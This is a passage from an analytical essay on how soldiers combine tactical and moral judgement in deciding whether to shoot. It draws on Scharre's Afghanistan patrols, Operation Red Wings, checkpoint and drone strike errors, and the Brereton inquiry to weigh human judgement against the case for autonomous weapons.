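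Soldiers use military judgement to list their options and estimate probabilities, and moral judgement to weigh the possible outcomes. Suppose a soldier sees a man who may be a herder or an enemy, and estimates a 0.3 chance that a comrade will die if the man is an enemy and is not shot. A soldier who counted each comrade's life as worth two herders' would fire if he was more than 63% sure the man was an enemy. One who thought that killing an innocent man was twice as bad as losing a soldier would wait until he was 87% sure. He could defend this by pointing out that soldiers have accepted some of the risks of war and the herder has not. The threshold would also change if a machine were watching and no soldier was at risk.

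Psychologists similarly describe decisions as a build-up of evidence. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* applies this idea to a laboratory task in which people see a figure on a screen and should shoot only if he has a gun. The paper acknowledges that the task differs from police work, where a gun is only one sign of threat and officers never face a button marked "don't shoot". Scharre's position was more like a police officer's, because even if he had clearly seen a rifle, he would still have had to decide whether to shoot.

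In another case from the interview, the weight given to each outcome mattered as much as its probability. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system showed five American nuclear missiles on their way. According to Scharre, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, later said he had thought it was 50/50 whether the attack was real. He distrusted the new system, and an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. He checked with the radar operators, who saw nothing, and reported a malfunction. Even odds of a real attack were a poor basis for a report that might start a nuclear war.

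### Why the girl does not fit the sum

Suppose Scharre's team had recognised the girl's radio and was 95% sure that she was scouting for the Taliban. With the numbers from the goatherd case, that probability is well over the threshold and the calculation favours shooting her, but nobody on the team considered doing so.

The calculation may be tactically wrong. The farmer had already seen the men, so it is doubtful that shooting her would have removed the danger.

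That answer is less convincing in a similar case from Iraq. A veteran writing in SOFREP's *War Stories* recalls a six-year-old whom soldiers at his outpost called the Flower Girl, because she brought them flowers in return for sweets and hugs. She also carried weapons for insurgents, and sometimes took ammunition across the street to them during firefights. He says that the rules of engagement allowed the soldiers to shoot her, that nearly everyone at the outpost knew what she was doing, and that no one ever fired at her. Stopping the ammunition would have had some military value. The soldiers were fond of her, and this may have protected her as much as her age did. The veteran also writes that other soldiers did shoot women and teenagers who were trying to kill them.

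It is more promising to examine the assumption that a hostile person's death is no loss. The goatherd's case also depends on it. If his life counted in full whether or not he was hostile, shooting would always take one life and holding fire would lead to at most 0.3 expected deaths, so no degree of certainty that he was hostile would justify shooting him. Any account of the decision has to explain why an enemy's life counts for less, and whether a child's does too.

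The philosopher Jeff McMahan explains this in terms of liability. In *Killing in War* (2009), he argues that people lose their right not to be attacked by being morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm. Wearing a uniform or being dangerous is not enough. Liability also depends on which side is in the right, so a Taliban fighter would be liable to attack by the Rangers only if the Rangers were fighting justly. A five-year-old who carries a radio because adults told her to has little or no responsibility for what follows, so she is not liable and her life counts in full. Even if her life counted for only three-tenths as much as a soldier's, shooting her to avoid a 0.3 chance of losing one soldier would not reduce the expected loss.

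Some philosophers reject the link between responsibility and liability. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that a person may kill an attacker who is about to kill him even if the attacker is entirely innocent, for instance because someone has drugged him. If she is right, the girl's innocence does not by itself rule out killing her. But the attackers in Thomson's argument are about to kill someone themselves, whereas the girl was passing on information that other people might use to kill.

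Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law, offers a different explanation in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), where he describes exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, an officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives the soldier strong arguments against doing so. The soldier admits that the friend may be right, but he thinks that the order settles what he should do and that it isn't for him to act on the merits. Similarly, the Rangers might have had a rule against shooting small children that excluded any tactical advantage from the decision, however sure they were about the radio.

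Raz's idea of exclusionary reasons needs some adjustment to fit this case. Such reasons stop people from acting on a consideration but still let them think about it, and Scharre's men apparently did not think about it. McDowell's idea of silencing is closer. Scharre mentions no order or rule about children, so the men would have had to bring their own, and they would have had good reason to. Raz describes a woman who refuses to decide on an investment's merits because she is too tired to trust her own judgement. Men who have climbed all night and are expecting an attack are in a similar state, and a fixed rule against shooting children will probably serve them better than a fresh calculation each time.

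The two explanations give different answers when more lives are at stake. Suppose the girl's report created a 30% chance that all six members of a patrol would die. The expected loss from holding fire would then be 1.8 lives, more than the one life that shooting her would take. McMahan would still not accept that comparison as enough to justify shooting her, because he thinks killing someone who is not liable can be justified only if it prevents a much greater harm. But his account allows the killing if it would save enough lives. Under a rule that excludes the tactical benefits, they don't count however large they become, unless the rule has an exception for disasters, which many people would want.

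Scharre's story doesn't show which explanation is true of his team, because the stakes never rose that high. The men's silence fits exclusion somewhat better than weighing, but the explanations work well together. A small child's lack of responsibility is a good reason to have a rule against shooting small children, and a soldier who has absorbed the rule doesn't have to work out the reason again in the field.

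### Moving, waiting and searching

The calculation for the goatherd compared shooting with walking away, but Scharre did neither. He moved to where he could see better and kept watching with his rifle ready. Suppose this cut the chance that a hostile man would kill a soldier from 0.3 to 0.05. When the man still had a 33% chance of being hostile, the expected loss from watching would have been less than 0.02 lives, compared with 0.10 for walking away and 0.67 for shooting.

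Scharre needed military judgement to find that option, because he had to know where the next gap in the rocks might be, how to reach it unseen and what to look for when he got there. But the option was so much better than shooting only because the herder's life counted. If it had counted for nothing, shooting at once would have had no downside in this calculation, and watching would have been a small and pointless risk. So moving along the rocks was a tactical act with a partly moral reason. Scharre may not have noticed the moral part, because he would have gone to the same place out of concern for Nick and Johnny.

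The tactical and moral motives diverge when looking longer becomes dangerous. *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, a paper on police training, describes an experiment in which suspects holding a gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire. Officers already aiming at them took 380 milliseconds to respond. An officer at close range who waits for proof may therefore get it too late. Scharre had time to wait until he heard singing, because he was 75 metres from a man whose back was turned.

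Accurate decisions are also associated with well-directed attention, according to the review *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*. In one study it covers, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18% to 71%. Scharre could not see the man's hands from his first position, which gave him another reason to move.

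The search that the men discussed after meeting the girl also combines tactical and moral reasoning. They would give up their cover, but they could avoid being reported without killing anyone. A soldier who gave no weight to the civilian's life would have less reason to consider a search.

Sometimes the morally better option is riskier for soldiers. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) discusses a situation that a US colonel described from Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting from the roof of an apartment building, and the Americans do not know whether there are families inside. They can destroy the building with artillery or an air strike, go in close and aim at the fighters, or withdraw and leave the building to the enemy. Going in close protects any families but puts the soldiers in more danger.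 The soldiers cannot sensibly settle the tactics first and consider morality afterwards, because each option is partly a decision about who should bear the risk.

### Can the two kinds of judgement be separated?

In one sense, tactical and moral reasoning can clearly be separated. A Pashto speaker could have established as a matter of fact whether the man was singing, without any view about how much risk soldiers should accept for a stranger. People can also get one part right and the other wrong. A soldier who honestly mistakes a rake for a rifle has misread the facts, while one who recognises the rake and fires anyway has done something much worse. A unit reviewing a bad shooting needs to tell these failures apart to know whether to train its soldiers to identify weapons more accurately or put someone on trial.

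Van Diggelen and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, need this kind of separation for their proposal. They want humans to make every moral decision in a team of people and machines, though a machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made. A guided torpedo that hits its target is only carrying out a decision. The case is less clear for a naval mine that explodes when it detects the sound of a certain kind of ship, or an unmanned boat with orders to neutralise anything it classifies as a threat. Van Diggelen and colleagues conclude that the boundary "is not clearly definable", and leave it to experts to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders.

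The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that even a finding of fact involves a moral judgement. No amount of evidence makes a scientist certain, so a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must have decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. The same is true of a soldier who reports "he's a scout" instead of "there is a one in three chance that he's a scout". Reporting the probability and leaving the decision to someone else would help, but somebody still has to choose when to stop looking, and on the mountain the same man both looked and decided.

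The categories also cause trouble. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre describes a man who is holding only a shovel but whom soldiers have just seen planting a bomb. He is an enemy because of what he did. If Scharre is right about the radio, the girl was a scout in the same factual sense. But calling her "hostile", and then giving her life the weight that the calculation gives a hostile man's, is a moral judgement presented as a description.

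This fits Aristotle's distinction between practical wisdom and cleverness, which is skill at finding the means to any end, good or bad. Thomas Aquinas, who built on Aristotle in the thirteenth century, counted military prudence as a kind of practical wisdom, and so as part of virtue. On their view, a brilliant tactician who did not care whom he killed would be clever but would lack a good soldier's judgement. Some callous men can plainly read a battlefield, so the view is more persuasive as a claim about what people bother to find out. A callous man in Scharre's place would have had much less reason to wait and listen.

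Tactical and moral questions can be separated, which is useful when training soldiers or reviewing what they did. It is much harder to divide the work into a tactical stage and a moral one. Van Diggelen and colleagues give locomotion as an example of a task that is not morally sensitive and that a machine could safely perform by itself. That is right for most journeys, but Scharre's movement was morally sensitive, because moving to another rock was his most important decision about the goatherd before he heard the song.

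## How good is human judgement in combat?

No innocent person died on either of the two patrols, and Scharre mentions no losses among his own men. Other soldiers have made the wrong judgement, some by sparing people who may then have brought about the deaths of their comrades, and others by killing people who were no threat. The evidence on both kinds of error is patchy, and the best-known American story of restraint that led to deaths is also one of the most disputed of the Afghan war.

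### The goatherds of Operation Red Wings

On the night of 27 June 2005, a helicopter took four US Navy SEALs to a mountain in eastern Afghanistan to look for a militia leader called Ahmad Shah. Local goatherds came across the team the next morning, and the SEALs let them go. About an hour later, Shah's fighters attacked and killed three of the SEALs, Michael Murphy, Danny Dietz and Matthew Axelson. The fighters also shot down a rescue helicopter, killing all 16 men on board. The fourth SEAL, Marcus Luttrell, survived because a villager, Mohammad Gulab, took him in.

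Most people know the story from Luttrell's memoir *Lone Survivor* (2007) or the 2013 film. In the memoir, the team worries about what journalists will say if it kills the goatherds, and votes on what to do. Luttrell calls letting them go "the stupidest, most southern-fried, lame brained decision I ever made in my life" (quoted in The World, 2016). Murphy, who led the team, could have decided without a vote, and his father later disputed that there had been one.

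Christopher Klein, writing for History.com, gives the usual account of the team's options. Killing unarmed civilians would have broken the rules of engagement and probably led to a court martial. If the SEALs had tied the men up, they would still have had to deal with a herd of bleating goats. Dietz tried to radio headquarters for instructions but could not get through. In SOFREP's *Operation Red Wings*, however, the team does report to its operations centre that it has been discovered.

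The usual moral, that mercy killed 19 men, depends on the disputed claim that the goatherds told the fighters where the team was. Gulab says they did not. In War History Online's *Marcus Luttrell*, he blames the noise of the helicopters, which people could hear all over the mountain. Pavliuk (2026) agrees in *Marcus Luttrell’s Interpretation of the Events of Operation “Red Wings”*, writing that Shah's men heard the SEALs arrive and were already preparing an ambush, and that nobody has substantiated the claim about the goatherds. His article is a polemic that accuses Luttrell of lying and cites an internet forum, but on this point he relies on a *Newsweek* investigation.

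The accounts also disagree on how many fighters there were. According to War History Online, Luttrell first reported 20 to 30 and later wrote of up to 200, while Gulab thinks there were between 10 and 35. The military journalist Ed Darack puts the number at 8 to 10. In a note defending Luttrell, SOFREP dismisses Darack's figure as illogical but admits there are discrepancies in Luttrell's dates and times. If the smaller figures are right, a handful of men on higher ground defeated the team, and the plan deserves much of the blame. Pavliuk criticises commanders for sending only four men, landing them about two kilometres from the village where Shah was, and giving them unreliable radios. In the hostile newsletter *Marcus Luttrell comes clean about Lone Survivor*, theiceman also blames failures of training and planning.

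Even if the goatherds did inform on the team, that doesn't mean the SEALs should have killed them. The girl on Scharre's mountain was probably helping an attack while the Rangers watched her, but the goatherds had only walked into the SEALs' hiding place, and killing them for what they might do next would have been murder. The SEALs could realistically have held the men for a while, or released them and left the mountain as fast as possible. Luttrell may have been right that releasing them was dangerous. But the law required the team to spare them, so the question is what harm came from obeying the law, and nobody has established that doing so caused the 19 deaths.

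### Letting enemy fighters go

Soldiers also sometimes spare people whom they could lawfully kill. At a meeting at West Point, an Army colonel told Scharre that his soldiers had once almost walked into a group of insurgents on a Baghdad street. The Americans greatly outnumbered the insurgents, who had no cover. The insurgents threw down their weapons and ran, and the Americans did not fire. The colonel was furious. He said that the insurgents had not surrendered and would return to fight, and that an autonomous weapon would have known to shoot.

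The law largely supported the colonel. Fighters who run away remain lawful targets unless they have clearly shown that they are surrendering. But throwing away a rifle is part of surrendering, and his soldiers had seconds to decide what it meant. The colonel also seems to have treated permission to shoot as a duty. Whether an autonomous weapon would have fired depends on its instructions.

Scharre's claim about the harm caused by the soldiers' restraint is harder to assess. The insurgents may have rearmed and killed Americans, or they may have gone home, and he does not report that anyone found out. The restraint may also have done some good, since an army that shoots men who have dropped their weapons gives its enemies less reason to drop them.

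The philosopher Michael Walzer collected older cases of this kind in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), and writers call them "naked soldier" cases after one of them. In the First World War, Robert Graves was looking through his rifle sights when he saw a German taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting him and passed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the man. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran past holding up his trousers. At Anzio in Italy in 1944, British soldiers saw a German strolling in the spring sunshine, argued about whether to kill him, and decided to scare him off. Their sergeant told them they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends where the British trenches were.

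Walzer accepts that the rules of war permitted killing all these men. He thinks the refusals to shoot matter because they show what it means for someone to have a right to life. For a moment, the soldier with the rifle stopped seeing an enemy and saw a man doing something he might have done himself. Some philosophers now use such cases to argue that a person should make the decision to fire.

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, sides with the sergeant. He points out that the German at Anzio had been trained to kill, would probably go back to killing, and, for all the British knew, might later execute prisoners. Heller adds that if enough soldiers refused to shoot, their side would lose, which would be a disaster if it was defending itself against aggression.

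Heller's argument from future danger would also justify killing wounded soldiers, who may recover and fight again, and prisoners, who may escape. The law forbids killing either, so it already accepts some risk from enemies whom soldiers spare. Heller could reply that those men are out of the fight for the present and the German in the sunshine was not. That is a fair description of where the law draws the line, but it doesn't explain why a soldier would be wrong to be more merciful than the law requires.

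Jeff McMahan's account of liability raises a different difficulty for Walzer. If a soldier becomes liable to attack by being responsible for an unjust threat, a German soldier at Anzio was as liable in the bath as in his trench. Graves's German may never have been liable if his side was in the right. On this view, the men who held their fire correctly saw their enemies as human, but that did not settle whether killing them was permissible.

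The sergeant thought his men had made a tactical mistake, and Walzer thinks they saw something important. Both could be right, which makes it hard to count these cases as errors. As Scharre says, such moments are very rare compared with the engagements in which soldiers do fire, so they have little effect on how many people die in a war.

### The claim that most soldiers will not shoot

Some writers believe reluctance to kill is much more common than these stories suggest. The US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall wrote after the Second World War that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen had fired at the enemy in battle. Dave Grossman, a former Army psychologist, used the figure in *On Killing* to argue that humans have an innate resistance to killing one another. Scharre repeats the figure without criticism. If the figure were sound, it would be important evidence about human judgement, because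 it would mean that most soldiers refuse to kill even when the law, their orders and their own safety all favour killing.

The figure isn't sound. The historian Roger Spiller examined Marshall's work in 1988 and found no sign in his surviving notebooks that he had compiled such statistics. Marshall said the figure came from group interviews with infantry companies straight after combat, but he gave varying totals for how many companies he had interviewed. An officer who had accompanied him to many of the interviews did not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen, a Canadian historian, later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had completed during the same war. The officers reported little difficulty in getting their men to shoot, and some complained that the men shot too much.

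Even an accurate count would have been hard to interpret. A rifleman might not fire because he sees no target, is keeping his head down, or doesn't want to reveal his position. A historian who counted only shots would have classed Scharre, who did not fire at the goatherd, as reluctant to fire.

Writers often add that better training had raised the firing rate to 90% or more by the Vietnam War, but without a reliable starting figure, nobody can say how much it rose. Heller uses the Vietnam figure to argue that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill when they are legally entitled to, so mercy hardly matters. But the figure refers to soldiers who fired at the enemy during combat, and would include a man who fired a hundred rounds in one battle and spared a bathing enemy the next morning. Nobody has a trustworthy number for how often soldiers hold back. This doesn't prove that they kill easily, and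 many suffer for years after killing someone.

### Killing people who were no threat

There is firmer evidence of soldiers killing people they should have spared. In March 2010, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the American and NATO forces in Afghanistan, told troops by video that they had shot "an amazing number of people" at checkpoints and from convoys, and that, as far as he knew, none had turned out to be a real threat. Many of the vehicles had been carrying families. The *New York Times* reported that such shootings had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 since the previous summer.

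A soldier at a checkpoint has seconds to decide whether a driver who keeps coming has a bomb or has not understood the signal to stop. McChrystal acknowledged how hard this was. His remark is damning about the shootings, but it is weak evidence of how accurately soldiers judged cars in general, because he did not say how many they let through.

Suppose 1,000 drivers ignore a first warning, and two of them are suicide bombers. The soldiers shoot both bombers and 3% of the other 998 drivers, or about 30 people. They have judged 97% of the harmless drivers correctly, but 30 of the 32 people they shot (94%) were harmless. When attackers are this rare, even careful soldiers will kill mostly innocent people if they shoot whenever a car looks suspicious.

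This doesn't excuse the shootings, because an army that knows attackers are rare can require stronger evidence before anyone fires. Soldiers who have seen a car bomb may find that rule hard to accept. The army can also put up clearer signs, or use barriers that stop a car without killing the driver. The example also shows why a single accuracy figure is a misleading way to judge a person or a machine.

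Soldiers have made similar mistakes with much more time to think. On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone crew in Nevada spent several hours watching three vehicles in the Afghan province of Uruzgan. The crew suspected that the vehicles were bringing fighters to attack American special forces nearby. Analysts in Florida watching the same video reported that children appeared to be on board. The crew was sceptical and called the children "adolescents" in its reports. When the passengers got out to pray, the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. The vehicles had already turned away from the American soldiers when helicopters attacked the convoy. The attack killed as many as 23 civilians, although the US military later counted 15 or 16 dead.

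Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated the strike for the Army, called the crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and found that it had deprived the commander on the ground of vital information. He also criticised the command posts meant to oversee the operation. The crew could see the vehicles and many of the passengers, but they failed because they had decided early on who the people were and interpreted everything else to fit. They were in no danger themselves, so fear for their own lives cannot explain their failure, although they were worried about the soldiers on the ground.

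On the mountain, Scharre considered the innocent explanation from the start and kept looking for evidence that would distinguish it from the hostile one. The Predator crew had better equipment and far more time to do this but did not, so having time to think is not enough to make people consider that they may be wrong.

### Deliberate killing

At the checkpoints and in Uruzgan, soldiers believed that the people they were shooting might be dangerous. An Australian inquiry led by Paul Brereton, a judge and Army Reserve major general, examined a different kind of killing. In November 2020, it reported credible information that Australian special forces in Afghanistan had unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents, and that 25 current or former members of the Australian forces had been involved, some as accessories. According to the inquiry, the victims were prisoners or other people who were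 plainly not fighting, and none of the killings was a disputable decision made in the heat of battle.

Brereton also reported credible information that patrol commanders had ordered junior soldiers to shoot prisoners to get their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers then placed "throwdowns", such as pistols, grenades or hand-held radios, beside the bodies so that the dead would look like lawful targets in photographs. "Credible information" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal court, and the inquiry was not a trial. Even so, its findings undermine any account of human judgement based only on men like Scharre. These soldiers belonged to an elite force and could tell quite well who was a threat. On both of Scharre's patrols, a radio would have been the best evidence against the person he was watching, and some Australian soldiers apparently carried radios to plant as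 false evidence.

The US Army's mental health surveys of deployed troops came closer to measuring how common the attitudes behind such crimes are, which an inquiry into the crimes doesn't show. In 2006, Army researchers gave anonymous questionnaires to 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, and for the first time asked about ethics. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. Scharre, drawing on the 2006 and 2007 surveys, reports that over a third of junior enlisted soldiers would have allowed torture to get important information about insurgents, and that fewer than half would have reported a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. About 5% said they had hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily. The roboticist Ronald Arkin uses these results to argue that robots might behave better.

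The surveys are better evidence of soldiers' attitudes than of their conduct. The researchers chose units that had seen a lot of combat, so the answers do not represent the whole force. Even though the surveys were anonymous, soldiers may have hidden what they had done or exaggerated their toughness. Torture also had support outside the military. In Pew Research Center polls from the same years, more than four in ten Americans said that torturing suspected terrorists was often or sometimes justified. Most importantly, the researchers did not ask how often soldiers had shot the wrong person. Scharre notes that the military dropped the ethics questions after 2007, which he takes as a sign of too little interest in the problem or even wilful blindness.

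There is some evidence that the attitudes recorded in 2006 can change. Christopher Warner and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2011 on an Army brigade in Iraq whose leaders used film scenes to discuss battlefield ethics with their soldiers. The share of surveyed soldiers who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36% before the training to 59% afterwards. The share who admitted to damaging property unnecessarily fell from 14% to 5%. However, the study had no comparison group, and soldiers who have just had ethics training know which answers their leaders want.

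### Does restraint also serve the mission?

The colonel in Baghdad assumed that restraint helped the enemy. Scharre connects this view with William Tecumseh Sherman, the American Civil War general, who held that a crueller war would end sooner. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Luke Condra, Joseph Felter, Radha Iyengar and Jacob Shapiro tested whether insurgents attacked more often where foreign troops had killed civilians.

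Researchers compared Afghan districts where international forces had harmed civilians with districts that had similar past trends in violence but no such incident. In an average-sized district, a typical incident of civilian harm led to about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks, and violence remained higher for months. The effect was local and built up over time. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was revenge, with relatives and neighbours of the victims joining or helping the insurgents. They found no similar effect in Iraq.

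This slightly changes the sums for the goatherd, which compared his life with the lives of the three Rangers and left out anything that might happen in the district later. Suppose that killing an innocent herder leads to six more attacks, each with a 3% chance of killing a soldier, for an expected loss of 0.18 soldiers' lives. When Scharre thought there was a 33% chance that the man was hostile, the expected loss from shooting him would have been 0.12 soldiers' lives (0.67 × 0.18), compared with 0.10 from walking away. On these invented numbers, even a commander who cared only about his own troops would have had a slight reason to hold fire.

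The result is uncertain because matching districts by their past violence cannot rule out that troops kill more civilians where fighting is about to get worse anyway. The lack of an effect in Iraq also suggests that the effect depends on the war. And Condra and colleagues studied harm to civilians, so their findings do not settle whether the colonel's men should have shot the fleeing insurgents. The findings are still evidence against the idea that sparing civilians always makes soldiers less safe. A soldier at a checkpoint in Afghanistan who waits a moment longer before firing takes a risk himself, but he may be protecting the next patrol.

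### Heller and the idealised human

Heller thinks critics of autonomous weapons ignore much of this record. He argues that when they say a machine could never judge as well as a soldier, they imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, controls his fear and anger, and does what he has decided to do. Heller says no such person exists. People who are able to make good decisions may still not make them, especially in combat, and he expects machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

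Heller's best illustration adapts an example from Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons. A frightened mother runs towards a soldier because her children are playing with toy guns near him. Human Rights Watch says that a human would recognise her fear and the children's game, whereas a machine might detect only armed people. Heller changes the soldier to a terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours and has recently seen a close friend die. He also makes the children 15-year-old boys and adds fighting all around. This soldier might well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or shoot before he has worked out what is happening.

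Heller supports this with a long review of psychological research. In one pair of studies, experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and verbal abuse from superiors. Their performance on tests of attention, memory and reasoning fell by more than it does when people are drunk. The finding applies to men very like Scharre's Rangers, who had climbed all night before they met the girl. In another study, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so it is unclear how much of this was due to tiredness and how much to obedience.

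Holding a gun may affect what people see. Jessica Witt and James Brockmole asked students to identify objects in pictures of men, and those holding a gun were more likely to say the man had one too. In another experiment, researchers made police officers anxious, and the officers shot almost one in five surrendering suspects, about twice as many as when they were calm.

Heller also doubts that experience or training can solve the problem. In one study, naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute simulations. The order in which the evidence arrived strongly affected their judgements, and they gave more weight to information that supported their final conclusions and recalled more of it. Experienced officers were as prone to these biases as trainees. This is evidence against applying Gary Klein's findings about expert fire commanders to every kind of military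 decision. But the researchers designed the simulations to bring out these biases, so the results show that experts have them, but not how often they lead to wrong decisions at sea.

Heller is less convincing about race. He describes 2002 experiments by Joshua Correll and colleagues in which people had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding either guns or harmless objects. The participants needed less certainty before shooting Black men. Heller presents them as police officers, but they were students and other civilians. When Correll and colleagues tested police officers in 2007, the officers were faster and more accurate than civilians. They still reacted more slowly to unarmed Black men than to unarmed white men, but they did not require less evidence before shooting Black men. Training had apparently kept the stereotype from affecting their final decision, though it had not removed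 it. Another study Heller cites does support him, because American military cadets more often mistook tools for guns after seeing Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing, but his case is weaker than he claims.

A more basic reply is that Heller risks comparing real soldiers with an idealised machine. His evidence about humans comes from experiments and disasters, but his claim that machines will comply with the law better than any soldier is a prediction. He admits that machines will struggle in some settings and that people will programme them. He expects those people to decide better than soldiers because they will have more time and less fear away from the battlefield.

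Several of Heller's own examples count against this. In August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after operators had tracked a car for about eight hours because they expected a car bomb. In 2015, American forces attacked a hospital in Kunduz run by Médecins Sans Frontières, partly because its arches resembled those of a nearby Taliban base, although arches are common in the region. Heller cites both as cases of confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. The Predator crew in Uruzgan showed the same bias. Many of the people who made these mistakes were working at a distance and had some time to think, much like the programmers in whom Heller places his hopes. If those programmers give a weapon a false belief about what the enemy looks like, its freedom from emotion and fatigue will not correct the error.

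Heller also argues that compassion saves few civilians compared with the number soldiers kill on purpose, and he cites a list of 20 conflicts in which fighters were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He thinks engineers could build a weapon that cannot be ordered to attack anyone it has identified as a civilian. But a government or militia that wants to massacre civilians is unlikely to buy that weapon, or to leave its restrictions in place. Heller's argument is stronger for the crimes Brereton described, because those soldiers were hiding what they did from an army that officially forbade it. A weapon that kept a reliable record and could not attack prisoners might have prevented some of those crimes.

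His case is strongest for honest mistakes. He cites the legal scholar Gregory McNeal's estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and the analyst Larry Lewis's estimate of 50% for Afghanistan. Both presumably cover only American or allied operations, since insurgents killed many civilians deliberately. If the estimates are roughly right, better identification could save more lives than mercy could. But "misidentification" includes both mistaking a phone for a pistol and mistaking a family for a Taliban convoy. Better cameras would help with the first mistake, but the crew in Uruzgan made the second even though they could see the family's vehicles clearly.

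### What would be a fair comparison?

Scharre agrees with Heller that people should compare autonomous weapons with war as soldiers actually fight it, not with an abstract ideal. That rules out Human Rights Watch's perceptive soldier, but it should also rule out treating Heller's terrified recruit as typical. Some soldiers are experienced and rested, and even frightened ones usually have others around them.

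The unit is therefore a better baseline than the individual. On the mountain, Nick and Johnny offered a second opinion by being unconcerned, and in Uruzgan the analysts in Florida were right about the children. Units also have rules, officers and military lawyers, though these safeguards often fail, as they did in Uruzgan. Members of a close-knit unit may also cover up for each other, as some Australians apparently did. A fair baseline would include the mistakes that comrades catch as well as those they share or hide.

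People and machines also have to be compared on the same job in the same conditions. A machine that identifies tanks in a desert more accurately than a gunner may still be unable to run a checkpoint. To compare them at a checkpoint, researchers would need to count how many harmless people each shot and how many attackers each missed, out of all the cars that approached. Those counts would not determine how many missed attackers are as bad as one dead family, so someone would have to make that moral judgement.

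The human standard that a machine would have to match can also change quickly. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, although the war was getting worse overall. McChrystal tightened the rules on air strikes in 2009, which was probably one of the reasons for the fall. A machine that outperformed the soldiers of 2008 might not have outperformed those of 2010. If armies are willing to spend heavily on weapons that harm fewer civilians, it is reasonable to ask what the same effort would achieve with soldiers.

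Armies do not have good counts of this kind, so people argue from stories, and the stories that get retold are not a fair sample. *Lone Survivor* was a best-seller and then a Hollywood film, but a film about a patrol that released some goatherds and walked home would not sell many tickets. Slate (2014) points out that the *Lone Survivor* film ends with a huge battle in Gulab's village that never took place. Costs of War's *Militarization of Movies and TV* (2025) describes how Pentagon public affairs officers work with film-makers to shape how the public sees the military, and adds that studios would probably make military films without this help because such films sell.

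A similar decision that ended better is much less famous. In February 1991, Iraqi children found a US Special Forces team led by Richard Balwanz in its hiding place. Balwanz decided not to shoot them. Iraqi soldiers soon arrived, and the team fought them off for hours with air support, but all of his men got out alive. Neither this outcome nor the one in Red Wings proves whether sparing the civilians was wise. But a soldier who has heard only of Red Wings will probably overestimate the danger of letting civilians go. Heller calls this availability bias, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind.

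Official records are also biased. If soldiers spare someone who comes back with fighters, their unit knows and may remember it for years. If they kill a harmless man, they may never learn that he was harmless, and they may report him as an enemy, honestly or not. If Scharre had shot the man on the mountain while the man was still only talking, he would not have heard him sing. He might have searched the body and found no radio, but many soldiers who fire from a distance have no chance to search the body. Most encounters in which nobody fires leave no record, although such records would be needed to show how often soldiers judge correctly.

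## What would a machine have to perceive and infer?

Scharre took a few minutes to decide that the man on the mountain was a herder, and he did it without a procedure. An engineer who wanted a machine to reach the same conclusion would have to break the decision into tasks, because a machine may do one of them very well and fail at the next. Leaving aside what is right, there are at least seven:

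1. **Detect** that a person is there.
2. **Identify** what he is carrying.
3. **Recognise** what he is doing.
4. **Know what is normal** for people in that valley.
5. **Infer his intention.**
6. **Notice what would be odd** if he were an enemy.
7. **Act to learn more**, for instance by moving, waiting or searching him.

Soldiers do not work through these in order. Scharre moved along the rocks before he knew what the man was holding, and he never found out.

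### People, rifles and radios

A machine would probably have done the early tasks better than the Rangers. When the goatherd dropped out of sight, Scharre had to creep along the summit to find him, and the rocks could still have hidden companions on either side. A small drone with a thermal camera could have found him and anyone with him in about a minute. It might also have shown his hands, although a crouching man in a cloak can hide a lot even from above.

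Identifying an object depends largely on having enough pictures of it. Scharre suggests in the 80,000 Hours interview that engineers could teach a machine to tell a rifle from a rake by collecting images of both in different light and from different angles.

Inferring whether someone is an enemy is harder than detecting whether he is armed. The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, imagines a machine that classifies as an enemy soldier every warm, human-sized shape within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. That might work against an army in trenches, but it would have classified every armed farmer and woodcutter in the Afghan mountains as an enemy, and a more accurate rifle detector would only find more of them. A cloak is even weaker evidence that someone is an enemy, since a man may keep his rifle under one because of the weather.

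The girl's radio is the clearest case where equipment would have outperformed the men's senses. A receiver covering the right frequencies could have detected her transmissions, and a direction-finding antenna might have traced them to her. If it picked up her words, software that understood Pashto could have shown whether she was reporting a position or talking to her mother. It might also have recognised the goatherd's song sooner than Scharre, who had to go by the sound of the man's voice.

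None of this requires the machine to hold the gun. The Rangers could have carried the receiver themselves.

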